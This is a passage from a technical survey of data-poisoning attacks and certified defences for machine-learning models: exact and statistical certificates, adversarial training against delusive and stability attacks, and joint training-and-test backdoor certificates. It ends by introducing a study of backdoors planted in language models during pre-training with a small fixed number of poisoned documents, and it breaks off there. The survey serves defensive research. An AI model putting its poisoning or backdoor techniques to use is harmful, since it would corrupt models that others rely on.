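Three other methods make different compromises. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin and colleagues, February 2026) calculates the true worst case for very small problems. *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2025) handles much larger networks but gives only a statistical guarantee. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) counts label changes for linear classifiers without assuming a particular training procedure.

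| Method | What the adversary can change | Largest problem | Example of a result | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract Gradient Training | Up to $b$ records, within a distance or without limit | Final layers of image networks | Retinal scans: still an improvement with almost 600 wrong labels per batch | Usually less than twice ordinary training |
| Exact certification | Up to $b$ records, within a distance or anywhere in a bounded region | One linear layer, 320 records | Exact worst case for up to 5 label flips among 100 records | Limit of 1 hour per problem |
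| Barrier certificates | Inputs of any number of records, within a distance | ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, 11 million parameters | At least 70% accuracy when images move by up to 0.52 ($\ell_2$), except in about 1.5% of sampled cases | 13 to 138 minutes |
| Label-change bounds | Labels only | Linear classifier, 80,136 records | Between 87 and 2,542 label changes on average | Under 6 minutes per test input on average |

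### Solving the whole training run

*Mixed-integer programming* finds the best solution to a problem that contains both continuous quantities and yes-or-no decisions. Sosnin and colleagues write the adversary's choices, every training step and the final test predictions as one such problem, whose solution is the most damaging attack possible. Because no step replaces the reachable parameters with a box, the answer is both sound and complete for the given initial weights and data order.

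The solver tracks the damage done by the worst attack it has found and a proven upper bound on the damage any attack can do. It divides the problem into smaller cases until the two values are equal. If time runs out first, the upper bound is still a valid certificate. In these experiments, the earlier incomplete methods could guarantee only 0% accuracy, partly because they do badly on such small training sets.

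One experiment used the records of 320 diabetes patients, each with a score for how far the disease had progressed. The adversary could change 50 of the scores by up to 0.5 each and wanted to prevent training from converging. The optimal attack made the training loss swing back and forth.

On 100 artificial points in two classes, the solver proved the worst case within an hour only for five or fewer label flips. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and Sosnin and colleagues report that their search program can try every combination of up to about four flips. Exact certification therefore gains little over brute force when the adversary can flip only a few labels. It is more valuable when the adversary changes inputs, because no search can try the infinitely many possible substitutes.

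### Barrier certificates

Engineers use *barrier certificates* to prove that a system such as a robot never enters a dangerous state. Taheri and colleagues treat training as the system and the parameters as its state. A state is unsafe if the model's accuracy on the test set has dropped by more than a chosen amount. They look for a function $B$ of the parameters with three properties:

- $B$ is at most 0 for all possible initial parameters.
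- $B$ is above 0 for all unsafe parameters.
- If $B$ is at most 0 before a training step, it is still at most 0 afterwards, whatever permitted change the adversary makes.

Training then starts on the safe side of the barrier and can never cross it. One function covers the whole training run, so the method doesn't have to track ranges that widen at every step. But the guarantee is about average accuracy and doesn't protect any particular test input.

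The same approach works for altered test inputs, although Taheri and colleagues consider only one kind of change at a time. Altered test inputs change only which parameters count as unsafe, not the training steps.

Nobody knows how to write down such a function for a real network, so Taheri and colleagues train a second network to act as $B$. For the ResNet18 result in the table, they fitted this second network on 2,000 training runs with poisoned data and tested it on 600 new runs. If it failed on more than about 1.5% of such runs, the chance of seeing no failures in 600 would be below 1 in 10,000.

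This is much weaker than a worst-case guarantee. The 1.5% refers to attacks drawn from the same process as the test runs, which used one known attack on 20% of the images. A real adversary would look for an attack in that 1.5% rather than pick one at random, or would use a method the test runs didn't include. Taheri and colleagues describe their certificate as independent of the attack and of the number of altered records, but its statistical guarantee can only apply to the kinds of runs they sampled.

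The same difference affects their comparison with the smoothing method of Weber and colleagues. For a guaranteed accuracy of 30% on CIFAR-10, they certified a radius of 0.12, compared with 0.05 for smoothing. The smoothing certificate covers every attack within its radius, so a smaller radius is to be expected.

The reported time for one MNIST certificate is 53 minutes on a laptop, but the certificate required 5,800 training runs. That leaves about half a second per run, so the reported time probably excludes most of the training.

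### The fewest label changes for a linear classifier

Gupta and colleagues study the smallest number of training labels, $r$, that an adversary must change so that some linear classifier fits all the training labels after the change and gives a chosen test input the class the adversary wants. This equals the fewest mistakes on the original training data made by any linear classifier that gives the test input that class. They prove that deciding whether $r$ is below a given value is NP-complete, so a fast method that always works is unlikely to exist.

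They calculate a lower and an upper bound instead. For the lower bound, they split the training set into parts, calculate exactly the fewest mistakes a classifier can make on each part, and add these numbers. A single classifier for the whole set can't do better on any part than the best classifier for that part, so the sum never exceeds the minimum for the whole set. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the test input with the desired label, train a classifier, and count its mistakes on the original records.

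On the largest dataset, a set of census records, the upper limit averaged about 3% of the training labels. The lower limit was zero for most test inputs but above 500 for 5% of them. In a set of handwritten digits, changing two of the 1,404 labels was enough for some linear model to classify a particular 0 as a 4.

The number $r$ depends on which classifiers are possible, not on which one a learner would choose. In the six-record example, changing the label of the record 1 allows a threshold of 1.7, which puts the input 1.5 in class 0, so $r$ is 1 for this input. But relabelling cannot raise the mean learner's threshold above 1.2, so no number of label changes would flip its prediction on that input.

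The value of $r$ can also overstate robustness when the data are noisy. If every linear classifier gets at least 1,000 of the original labels wrong, $r$ is at least 1,000 for every test input, including those right next to the boundary. But an ordinary learner doesn't have to fit all the labels, so a few changes might be enough to flip its prediction. The lower limit is therefore a certificate only for learners that fit every training label.

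To test how well the upper limit works as an attack, Gupta and colleagues changed the labels it identified and trained new classifiers. These classifiers assigned the desired class to almost all the test inputs for a set of tweets, but to only 33% for the census data and 17% for the digits.

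## Adversarial training on altered data

Unlike an adversary who changes only a few training records, one who can move every input a short distance may leave no clean records to learn from. Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data doesn't help, because the adversary has altered every part. Researchers have therefore tested whether *adversarial training*, the standard defence against altered test inputs, also works here. It can preserve most of a model's ordinary accuracy, but altered training data can weaken the robustness to altered test inputs that it normally provides.

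### Training on the worst nearby inputs

Ordinary training looks for a model $f$ with a low average loss $\ell$ on the training records. Adversarial training first moves each input to the worst point within a distance $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_f\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so researchers usually approximate it with *projected gradient descent* (PGD). PGD starts at a random point in the ball around $x_i$ and takes several small steps that raise the loss. Whenever a step leaves the ball, PGD moves the point back inside. The network then trains on the resulting inputs. Because the worst inputs change with the network, the search must be repeated for every batch. With seven search steps, each update takes about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

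The method also reduces the accuracy of a standard ImageNet network from 76.1% to 47.9%, according to *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021).

### Max–min and min–max

In adversarial training, the learner chooses a model and the adversary then chooses the worst inputs for it. Poisoning reverses this order. The adversary chooses a training set $D'$, and the learner responds with the model that fits it best:

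$$\max_{D'}\ R(f_{D'}) \quad\text{where}\quad f_{D'} = \arg\min_f L(f, D').$$

Here $L$ is the average loss on the training set and $R$ is the error on clean test data.

It is an advantage to move second. For any loss and any collection of training sets,

$$\max_{D'}\min_f L(f,D')\ \le\ \min_f\max_{D'} L(f,D').$$

To prove this, take any dataset $D_0$ and any model $f_0$. The lowest loss any model has on $D_0$ is at most $L(f_0, D_0)$, which is at most the highest loss of $f_0$ on any dataset. This is true for every pair, including the dataset that makes the left side largest and the model that makes the right side smallest.

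Suppose there are two datasets and two models. Model A has a loss of 0.1 on the first dataset and 0.5 on the second, and model B has the reverse. A learner who sees the dataset before choosing a model can always get a loss of 0.1, but one who has to choose before seeing it risks a loss of 0.5.

If $D'$ can be any version of the clean data in which each input has moved by at most $\varepsilon$, the right side of the inequality is the loss that adversarial training minimises on the clean data. Both sides measure the loss on $D'$, whereas the attacker cares about errors on clean test data, so the inequality does not show that a learner who can cope with altered test inputs can also cope with poisoning.

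A successful attack can even lower the training loss. Suppose the adversary adds a faint pattern to every cat picture and a different one to every dog picture. A network can fit these pictures almost perfectly by learning the patterns, but then fail on clean pictures, which don't have them. The inequality still holds, but it doesn't rule out this failure.

Steinhardt and colleagues' limit avoids the problem because their adversary only adds records. The clean records stay in the training set, so a low total loss implies a low loss on them. When the adversary may have altered every record, the learner needs another way to connect the altered data with the clean data.

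### A bound on clean error

*Delusive attacks* make small changes to correctly labelled training inputs in order to raise the error on clean test data. Some researchers call the altered records *unlearnable examples*, because the owner of a dataset can use the same technique to stop others from training a good model on it. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, found a simple guarantee against these attacks. Let $\hat D$ be the altered version of $D$. If no input has moved by more than $\varepsilon$, then for every model $f$,

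$$R(f, D)\ \le\ R_{\text{adv}}(f, \hat D),$$

where $R$ is the average loss and $R_{\text{adv}}$ the average worst-case loss within a radius of $\varepsilon$.

The proof relies on distance being symmetric. If the adversary moved $x$ to $\hat x$, then $x$ lies in the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $\hat x$. The worst loss in that ball is therefore at least as high as the loss at $x$. For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and the adversary moved an input from 2.0 to 2.4, the ball around 2.4 runs from 1.9 to 2.9 and includes 2.0. Averaging this bound on the loss over all records gives the inequality.

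*Better Safe Than Sorry* states the result for distributions instead of finite datasets. It uses the *∞-Wasserstein distance*, which is at most $\varepsilon$ if one can pair clean and altered records so that the two records in each pair have the same label and lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other.

A learner who has only the altered data can reduce the right side of the inequality by adversarial training. The guarantee requires a radius at least as large as the attacker's, because a smaller ball around an altered input may not contain the clean one, but a larger radius makes the bound looser. In practice, PGD may also miss the worst input, and a low adversarial loss on the training records may not carry over to new ones.

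The bound is loose even when the training data is unaltered. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) later reported that a network adversarially trained on clean CIFAR-10 images classified 82.2% of clean test images correctly, but only 47.0% under the strongest test-time attack. With $\hat D = D$, the highest clean accuracy the inequality could guarantee for this network is 47.0%.

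### Why weak features matter

Tao and colleagues explain the defence with a simple model. Each record has one strong feature, whose mean is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and $d$ weak features with means $\eta$ and $-\eta$. Every feature has normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A weak feature is almost useless on its own, but the $d$ weak features together can be very informative.

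With $\eta = 0.01$, $\sigma = 1/3$ and $d = 30{,}000$, the best classifier for the clean data is almost always right. Suppose an adversary shifts every weak feature of every training record by 0.02 towards the opposite class. The shift is small compared with the noise, but it reverses the sign of every weak mean. The best classifier for the altered data therefore gives every weak feature a weight of the wrong sign, and its accuracy on clean data is 0.13%.

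Adversarial training with a radius of 0.02 gives the weak features no weight, because a change of that size can reverse their correlation with the label. The strong feature's mean drops only from 1 to 0.98 in the worst case, so the classifier uses only that feature and is 99.87% accurate on clean data.

### Six attacks on image classifiers

In the main experiment, Tao and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image by up to 0.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm. Ordinary training on the clean images gave 93.0% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy on clean test images after training on altered ones. Each result comes from one run.

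| Change to each training image | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an ordinary model see a different class | 38.7% | 86.0% |
| Makes the image easier to classify | 72.9% | 89.2% |
| One pattern per class, pointing to a different class | 19.1% | 88.1% |
| One pattern per class, pointing to the correct class | 19.4% | 88.0% |
| One random pattern per class | 11.6% | 87.7% |

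Random patterns did the most damage, reducing accuracy almost to the 10% expected from guessing, and took six seconds to generate. An earlier attack that optimised its changes with a second network took about five days. Adversarial training also withstood this earlier attack.

Another experiment allowed changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. Adversarial training on clean data gave 85.2% accuracy, and adversarial training on data altered by the six attacks gave 82.8% to 86.7%, so most of the loss in accuracy came from the defence rather than the attacks. Training with random noise of the same size gave only 10.5% to 63.4%. Random noise rarely produces the worst input in the ball, which the proof requires.

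In practice, a smaller radius than the theorem requires often works better. Against attacks of size 0.5, the best radius was about 0.4 for the two attacks with optimised class patterns, about 0.25 for the two with individual changes, and about 0.1 for random patterns. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) also reports that adversarial training weakens poisons of this kind even when the training radius is smaller than the poison's.

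The allowed changes can be large and limited to one part of the input. Tao and colleagues used images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, either of which was enough to identify the class. Ordinary networks relied entirely on the digit, and their accuracy fell to about 49% when the digits were random. Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training with small changes to the whole image, but it didn't help. Tao and colleagues instead let the digit change completely and kept the photograph fixed. Their networks were then 89% to 91% accurate with random digits.

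### Poisons made for adversarial training

Attackers can also design their changes with adversarial training in mind. In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) challenged the consensus that the defence is safe if its radius is at least as large as the attacker's. Their attack gives the training data "entangled features", which make the data less useful with or without adversarial training.

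This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only bounds the clean error by the adversarial error on the altered data. If an attack makes that adversarial error large, the theorem allows the clean error to be large too.

More recent results are mixed. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that adversarial training on its altered images reached only 74.5% accuracy, 21.5 percentage points less than training on the originals. The baseline seems to be ordinary training, so part of the gap would be the accuracy that adversarial training usually loses. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) cites the bound by Tao and colleagues and finds that two other attacks aimed at adversarial training work only if the defender's radius is less than half the attacker's. It lists the attack by Wen and colleagues separately as one that can reduce the benefit of adversarial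 training.

### Many small changes and a few large ones

The theorem assumes that every training record may move a little, whereas the adversaries in most earlier sections replace a few records with anything. The bound doesn't transfer from one case to the other. In the first section's example, replacing the record 3 with 33 moves it by 30, so the theorem would require a radius of 30. No threshold can separate the two classes if each of the six records can move that far, so adversarial training would learn nothing. The theorem doesn't cover changed labels, because no movement of the input can undo them.

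For error rates, one can extend the argument by counting every replaced record as a mistake. If the adversary replaces $k$ of $n$ records and moves the others by at most $\varepsilon$, the model's error rate on the clean training set is at most its adversarial error rate on the altered set plus $k/n$. Replacing 1% of the records then adds one percentage point to this bound. But the error rate is an average, and an attacker who wants to change one particular prediction may need to replace only a few records.

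*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) adapts adversarial training to attacks of this kind. During training, a simulated attacker alters records to make the model misclassify chosen targets, and the model learns to classify both the altered records and the targets correctly. The paper reports that this defence protects better and reduces accuracy less than ordinary adversarial training or differentially private gradient descent, but it provides no certificate of robustness.

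### Damage to test-input robustness

Adversarial training is meant to make models robust to altered test inputs as well as accurate on clean ones. In 2022, Tao and colleagues asked whether models still gain this robustness when they are adversarially trained on altered data. They call an attack on this robustness a *stability attack*.

In the model with strong and weak features, the adversary now shifts every training feature by $\varepsilon = 0.02$ towards the *correct* class. The strong mean rises to 1.02 and the weak means rise from 0.01 to 0.03. Adversarial training with the same radius subtracts 0.02 from each, returning them to 1 and 0.01. The learner therefore ends up with the classifier that ordinary training would produce on clean data, which also uses the weak features. If an attacker then shifts the test input by 0.02 per feature, this classifier is right at most 0.13% of the time,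 while one that uses only the strong feature is still right 99.8% of the time.

Real networks lost only part of their robustness. The table shows the accuracy of networks trained adversarially with a radius of 8/255, either on clean data or on data shifted towards the correct class by up to the same amount.

| Dataset | Clean test images, before → after | Attacked test images, before → after |
|---|---|---|
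| CIFAR-10 | 82.2% → 88.1% | 47.0% → 35.4% |
| Street-view house numbers | 94.0% → 96.1% | 50.5% → 35.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.2% → 62.2% | 24.3% → 18.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.3% → 55.9% | 18.5% → 12.5% |

Accuracy on clean images went up in every case, so someone who checked only that number would think the data had improved.

A larger radius during training solves the problem in theory. The altered training input and any altered test input that the model has to withstand are both within $\varepsilon$ of the clean input, so by the triangle inequality they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. Adversarial training with a radius of $2\varepsilon$ therefore minimises an upper bound on the adversarial risk at radius $\varepsilon$ for clean data. In the model with weak features, a radius of $\varepsilon + \eta$ is enough, which is 0.03 in the example.

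On CIFAR-10, a radius of 14/255 worked best. It raised accuracy under attack from 35.4% to 48.6%, slightly above the 47.0% from training on clean data with the usual radius. Accuracy on clean test images fell from 88.1% to 80.0%.

The attack on the training data depends on altering most of the dataset. Against a somewhat weaker test-time attack, accuracy was 50.6% both with clean training data and when the adversary had altered a fifth of the images. It fell to 47.0% with three fifths altered and to 37.6% with all of them altered.

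### Smaller certified radii

Certified defences for test inputs have the same weakness. In *How Robust Are Randomized Smoothing Based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues attacked classifiers that vote over noisy copies of an input and certify a larger radius when the vote is more one-sided. They first used a poisoning attack designed for ordinary training, which reduced an ordinary network's accuracy on pictures of ships in CIFAR-10 from 92.7% to 0.4%. Networks trained for certified robustness lost less than five percentage points, and one gained slightly.

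They then designed an attack to reduce the average certified radius of one class. It altered only the training images of that class, by at most 0.03 per pixel value, and kept the correct labels. The table shows the results for the ship class at a noise level of $\sigma = 0.25$, with misclassified images counted as having a radius of 0.

| Training method | Average radius, clean → altered data | Certified accuracy, clean → altered data |
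|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on the training images | 0.52 → 0.06 | 85.8% → 26.8% |
| Maximising the certified radius directly | 0.59 → 0.38 | 83.8% → 72.4% |
| Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier | 0.50 → 0.27 | 78.8% → 55.8% |

The average falls partly because the network misclassifies more images. But with Gaussian noise, the average among correctly classified images also fell, from about 0.61 to 0.22. The certificates cover less but remain valid, because the smoothing proof makes no assumptions about the training data.

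Mehra and colleagues also analyse a linear classifier that works like the mean learner in the first section. The best attack on class 0 moves its training records away from class 1. In the six-record example, subtracting 1 from each of −3, −2 and −1 lowers the threshold from 0 to −0.5. Clean class 0 inputs are then 0.5 closer to the threshold, so their certified radius shrinks by 0.5.

For this learner, moving some of the records farther has the same effect as moving all of them a shorter distance. Moving one of the three records down by 3 puts the threshold at −0.5, as does moving all three down by 1, and moving one down by 30 puts it at −5. The median learner's threshold also falls to −0.5 when all three records move down by 1, but a single record can't push it any lower.

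The attack on neural networks can also work when it alters few records. Changing pixel values by up to 0.06 in 500 images, or 1% of the training set, reduced the average radius of five chosen test images from 0.63 to 0.26.

### Adversarial training and backdoors

Adversarial training can also make a model easier to poison. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) put a small visible pattern on 5% of the training images, all correctly labelled and from one class. They then measured how often the pattern made a network assign other images to that class.

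| Dataset | Accuracy on attacked test images, ordinary → adversarial training | Success of the planted pattern, ordinary → adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% → 93.4% | 17.2% → 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% → 48.9% | 64.1% → 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% → 18.4% | 3.9% → 65.4% |

A certified training method had a similar effect on MNIST, raising the success rate from 36.3% to 92.4%. Weng and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training discouraging a network from relying on features that small changes can destroy. A conspicuous pattern survives such changes and predicts the class well, so the network learns it more readily. However, a subtler pattern that only removed the blue from a small area also worked better after adversarial training.

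Later experiments show that this isn't a general rule. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), a planted pattern worked every time after ordinary training but at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that the result depends on which changes the network trains against. For example, training on spatially altered images protected well against patterns confined to a small patch. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) proves that, for models that predict from similarity to the training records, adversarial training weakens poisoning with duplicated, mislabelled records.

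Visible patterns lie outside the ball used in adversarial training, but that doesn't seem to be the only reason the training fails to stop backdoors. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tested a pattern that is a small adversarial perturbation on three network architectures. Adversarial training made the networks much more robust to ordinary test-time attacks, but the backdoor worked as often as before.

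## Backdoors, which change both training set and test input

Adversarial training can miss a backdoor because the adversary plants a pattern in the training data and then adds that pattern to the test input. Either change alone may have no effect, since the poisoned model can behave normally on inputs without the pattern, and the pattern would usually not affect a model trained on clean data.

### Robustness to both changes together

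A prediction is *jointly robust* at budget $b$ and radius $\rho$ if

$$F(D', x') = F(D, x) \quad \text{whenever } d_H(D, D') \le b \ \text{ and } \ \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \rho.$$

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition with any measure of distance between training sets. Setting $\rho = 0$ gives training-set robustness, and setting $b = 0$ gives test-input robustness. A jointly robust prediction is therefore robust in both of these ways, but a prediction can be robust in both ways without being jointly robust.

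For example, the median learner from the first section keeps its prediction at 2 under any input shift smaller than 2. The prediction also stays the same if any single training record is replaced, because one new record can raise the threshold from 0 to at most 0.5. But an adversary who can do both can raise the threshold to 0.5 and move the input from 2 to 0.4, which flips the prediction. This shift of 1.6 is within the certified radius, but that radius was computed for the clean model. If one record may change, only shifts smaller than 1.5 are safe.

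A neural network can lose much more of its radius, because it can learn a special rule for the pattern and leave its other predictions alone. Four predictions matter:

| | Original input | Altered input |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training set | $F(D, x)$ | $F(D, x')$ |
| Poisoned training set | $F(D', x)$ | $F(D', x')$ |

A training-set certificate for the original input guarantees that the two predictions in the left column agree. A test-input certificate for the clean model guarantees the same for the top row. Neither covers $F(D', x')$, the prediction the attacker wants to change.

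In practice, the defender may have only the poisoned data $D'$ and the altered input $x'$. Certificates computed from these guarantee that $F(D', x')$ agrees with $F(D', x)$ and with $F(D, x')$. They don't guarantee that it agrees with $F(D, x)$, the prediction without any tampering.

### When a training-set certificate is enough

A training-set certificate for the altered input still proves that $F(D', x') = F(D, x')$, so the poisoned records did not change this prediction. Wang and Feizi state that this protects against backdoors if the attacker cannot succeed by altering the test input alone. Under that assumption, $F(D, x') = F(D, x)$, so the poisoned model's prediction $F(D', x')$ also equals $F(D, x)$.

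This assumption is plausible for a small coloured square in the corner of a photograph or a meaningless phrase in a prompt, since neither should change a clean model's output. It is less plausible for the backdoor at the end of the previous section, because its pattern was itself an adversarial perturbation. A joint certificate doesn't depend on this assumption.

### Splitting the features instead of the records

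Partitioned training gives each model its own records, so a bad record can change only one vote. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) splits the features instead. Each model trains on every record but uses only its own share of the features, in both training and testing. An altered feature can therefore change only one vote, even if the adversary alters it in both the training set and the test input.

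The certificate is again half the vote margin, rounded down. If $A_{\text{train}}$ and $A_{\text{test}}$ are the sets of features that the adversary alters in the training data and in the test input, the prediction is safe as long as

$$\lvert A_{\text{train}} \cup A_{\text{test}} \rvert \le r.$$

A pattern that covers the same five pixels in the training images and in the test image uses only five pixels of the budget. If the pattern appears in a different place in each image, every pixel position it covers in any of them counts toward the budget.

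The adversary may alter these features in all the training records. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of a sensor network in which each feature comes from a different sensor. Someone who controls one sensor can falsify one value in every record, so splitting the records among models wouldn't help. But splitting the features doesn't protect against a replaced record, which can differ from the original in every feature. The main version of the guarantee also assumes that the adversary doesn't change the labels.

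The table compares this method with an improved version of randomised ablation, which certifies robustness only to changes in the test input. The certificates are medians over all test inputs. A predicted temperature counts as correct if it is within 3°C of the true value, and a predicted house price if it is within 15%.

| Dataset | Features | Split features: certificate (accuracy) | Ablation, test input only: certificate (accuracy) |
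|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 pixels | 13 (62.4%) | 10 (64.7%) |
| MNIST | 784 pixels | 12 (87.2%) | 10 (93.1%) |
| Weather | 128 | 4 (76.1%) | 1 (75.2%) |
| House prices | 352 | 3 (65.5%) | 1 (67.2%) |

The CIFAR-10 result used 115 models, each given only about nine pixels spread evenly over the image. With 180 models, 41% of predictions were certified for 25 pixels, which allows for 1.25 million altered pixels across the 50,000 training images. Hammoudeh and Lowd calculate that RAB, the smoothing method of Weber and colleagues, certifies the equivalent of at most three completely altered pixels in the training and test data together.

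They describe RAB as the only other certificate for both kinds of change. Saxena and colleagues disagree, listing RAB among methods whose definition of backdoor robustness doesn't capture joint changes.

### Privacy profiles

A backdoor's trigger can be a faint pattern that covers every pixel, and the poisoned records can be entirely new. Saxena and colleagues handle such changes by randomizing training and adding Gaussian noise to the test input. The smoothed classifier predicts the most probable class over both sources of randomness.

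If both stages are differentially private, adding up their $\varepsilon$ values gives a joint certificate, but a loose one. Saxena and colleagues instead use the *privacy profile*, which gives the smallest possible $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$. If an outcome has probability $p$ before the attack, its probability afterwards is at least $e^{-\varepsilon}(p - \delta(\varepsilon))$. This holds for every $\varepsilon$, so one can choose the value that gives the strongest bound. With $p_1$ as the probability of the winning class and $p_2$ as that of the runner-up, the prediction is safe if

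$$\max_{\varepsilon} e^{-\varepsilon}\big(p_1 - \delta(\varepsilon)\big) + \max_{\varepsilon} e^{-\varepsilon}\big(1 - p_2 - \delta(\varepsilon)\big) > 1.$$

The first term is the winner's lowest possible probability under the attack. The second is the lowest possible total probability of all classes except the runner-up. If the two terms add up to more than 1, the winner must still be more probable than the runner-up.

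The "primal" view in the paper's title measures how reliably someone could tell from the output whether the data had changed. The profile, or "dual" view, contains the same information, but a computer can combine the profiles of very different kinds of randomness, which is hard to do in the primal view.

**Partitioned training.** Suppose someone trains $N$ models on separate parts of the data, picks one at random and gives it the noisy test input. If $R$ parts contain altered records, the combined profile is

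$$\delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{R}{N} + \Big(1 - \frac{R}{N}\Big)\,\delta_{\text{test}}(\varepsilon),$$

where $\delta_{\text{test}}$ is the profile of the noise on the test input.

For example, suppose there are 100 models, two classes, and a winner with a probability of 0.95. An adversary has altered 20 of the parts. In the worst case, those 20 models were always right before the attack and are always wrong after it. The other 80 must then have been right with an average probability of $(0.95 - 0.20)/0.80 = 0.9375$. For the winner to stay above one half overall, this average has to stay above $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the test input can therefore move by up to

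$$\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.9375) - \Phi^{-1}(0.625)\big) \approx 1.22\,\sigma.$$

The same calculation for other budgets gives a trade-off between the two kinds of change:

| Altered parts | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified radius | 1.64σ | 1.45σ | 1.22σ | 0.90σ | 0.42σ | 0 |

With no altered parts, this radius equals the ordinary smoothing radius. It reaches zero when 45 parts are altered, which is enough to eliminate the vote margin. As in ordinary partitioned training, replacing one record can alter two parts.

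The second version uses DP-SGD, a standard way to train neural networks privately. Each step draws a random batch, clips each record's gradient to a maximum length and adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the clipped gradients. If the adversary can make $R$ additions and deletions in total, Saxena and colleagues certify each possible split separately, such as three additions and seven deletions when $R = 10$. This takes $R + 1$ calculations but gives a stronger result than using a single profile for all splits.

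They compute the exact certificate numerically, and observe that each training step behaves almost like ordinary Gaussian noise at their settings. Under this approximation, the two budgets combine like the shorter sides of a right triangle. A prediction with probability $p$ is safe if

$$\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{s^2}\cdot\frac{EB}{n} + \frac{\rho^2}{\sigma^2}} < \Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $E$ is the number of passes over the $n$ training records, $B$ is the batch size, and $s$ is the training noise relative to the clipping length. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, $E = 10$, $B = 128$, $n = 50{,}000$ and $s = 3$. With $p = 0.99$, the certificate covers about 43 added or deleted records if the test input doesn't change, 39 if the input can move by $\sigma$, and 22 if it can move by $2\sigma$.

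Saxena and colleagues tested both versions on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and plotted certified accuracy against the number of added or deleted records, for several sizes of test perturbation. For poisoning alone, they certified more predictions than an earlier analysis of DP-SGD. They say the earlier analysis also failed to account for the extra influence of several changed records. All their models started from a network trained on ImageNet, and the certificates don't cover changes to the ImageNet data.

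The private version requires many training runs, whereas partitioned training needs only its $N$ models, which can serve for every test input.

### Noise on the data, measured by f-divergences

Rose and Oprea put all the randomness in the data and make no assumptions about the learner. They sample the training set, add noise to it, and also add noise to the test input. Their adversary has four separate budgets: the number of replaced records, the largest change to each input, the largest change to each label, and the largest change to the test input.

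An *f-divergence*, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the section on label smoothing, measures how different two probability distributions are. The simplest to use here is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

Suppose the sample contains $k$ of the $n$ training records, drawn with replacement, and the adversary has altered $m$ of the $n$. Each altered input may have moved by up to $\varepsilon_f$, and the test input by up to $\varepsilon_{te}$. If $s$ of the sampled records are bad, the total shift, relative to Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$, is at most

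$$r_s = \frac{\sqrt{s\,\varepsilon_f^2 + \varepsilon_{te}^2}}{\sigma}.$$

The total variation distance for this shift is $2\Phi(r_s/2) - 1$. Since $s$ is random, one averages over its possible values:

$$\tau = \sum_{s=0}^{k} \Pr[s \text{ bad records in the sample}]\,\big(2\Phi(r_s/2) - 1\big).$$

For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 records are bad, each sample contains 50 records, and each change is at most half of $\sigma$. About 60% of samples then contain no bad records. By changing both the training data and the test input, the adversary can lower the winner's probability by at most 0.23, so a prediction with probability 0.9 is safe. Changing only the training data could lower it by up to 0.09, and changing only the test input by up to 0.20. The joint effect is smaller than their sum because the shifts combine under the square root.

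Without sampling, as in RAB, the total shift would be five times $\sigma$, and no useful number of trained models could certify the prediction.

For stronger certificates, Rose and Oprea use a whole family of f-divergences called *hockey-stick divergences*, which contain the same information as a privacy profile. They can therefore derive Saxena and colleagues' result for partitioned training as a special case, where the parts are the possible samples and noise is added only to the test input.

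The three joint guarantees cover different adversaries:

| Guarantee | Change to the training data | Change to the test input |
|---|---|---|
| Hammoudeh and Lowd | A few features, in any number of records | A few features, from the same budget |
| Saxena and colleagues | Some records added or deleted, with any content | A bounded distance |
| Rose and Oprea | Some records replaced, with limits on each change | A bounded distance |

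Saxena and colleagues also certify a version in which some training images can move a short distance.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

All these experiments used small images or tables. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model during pre-training. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount.

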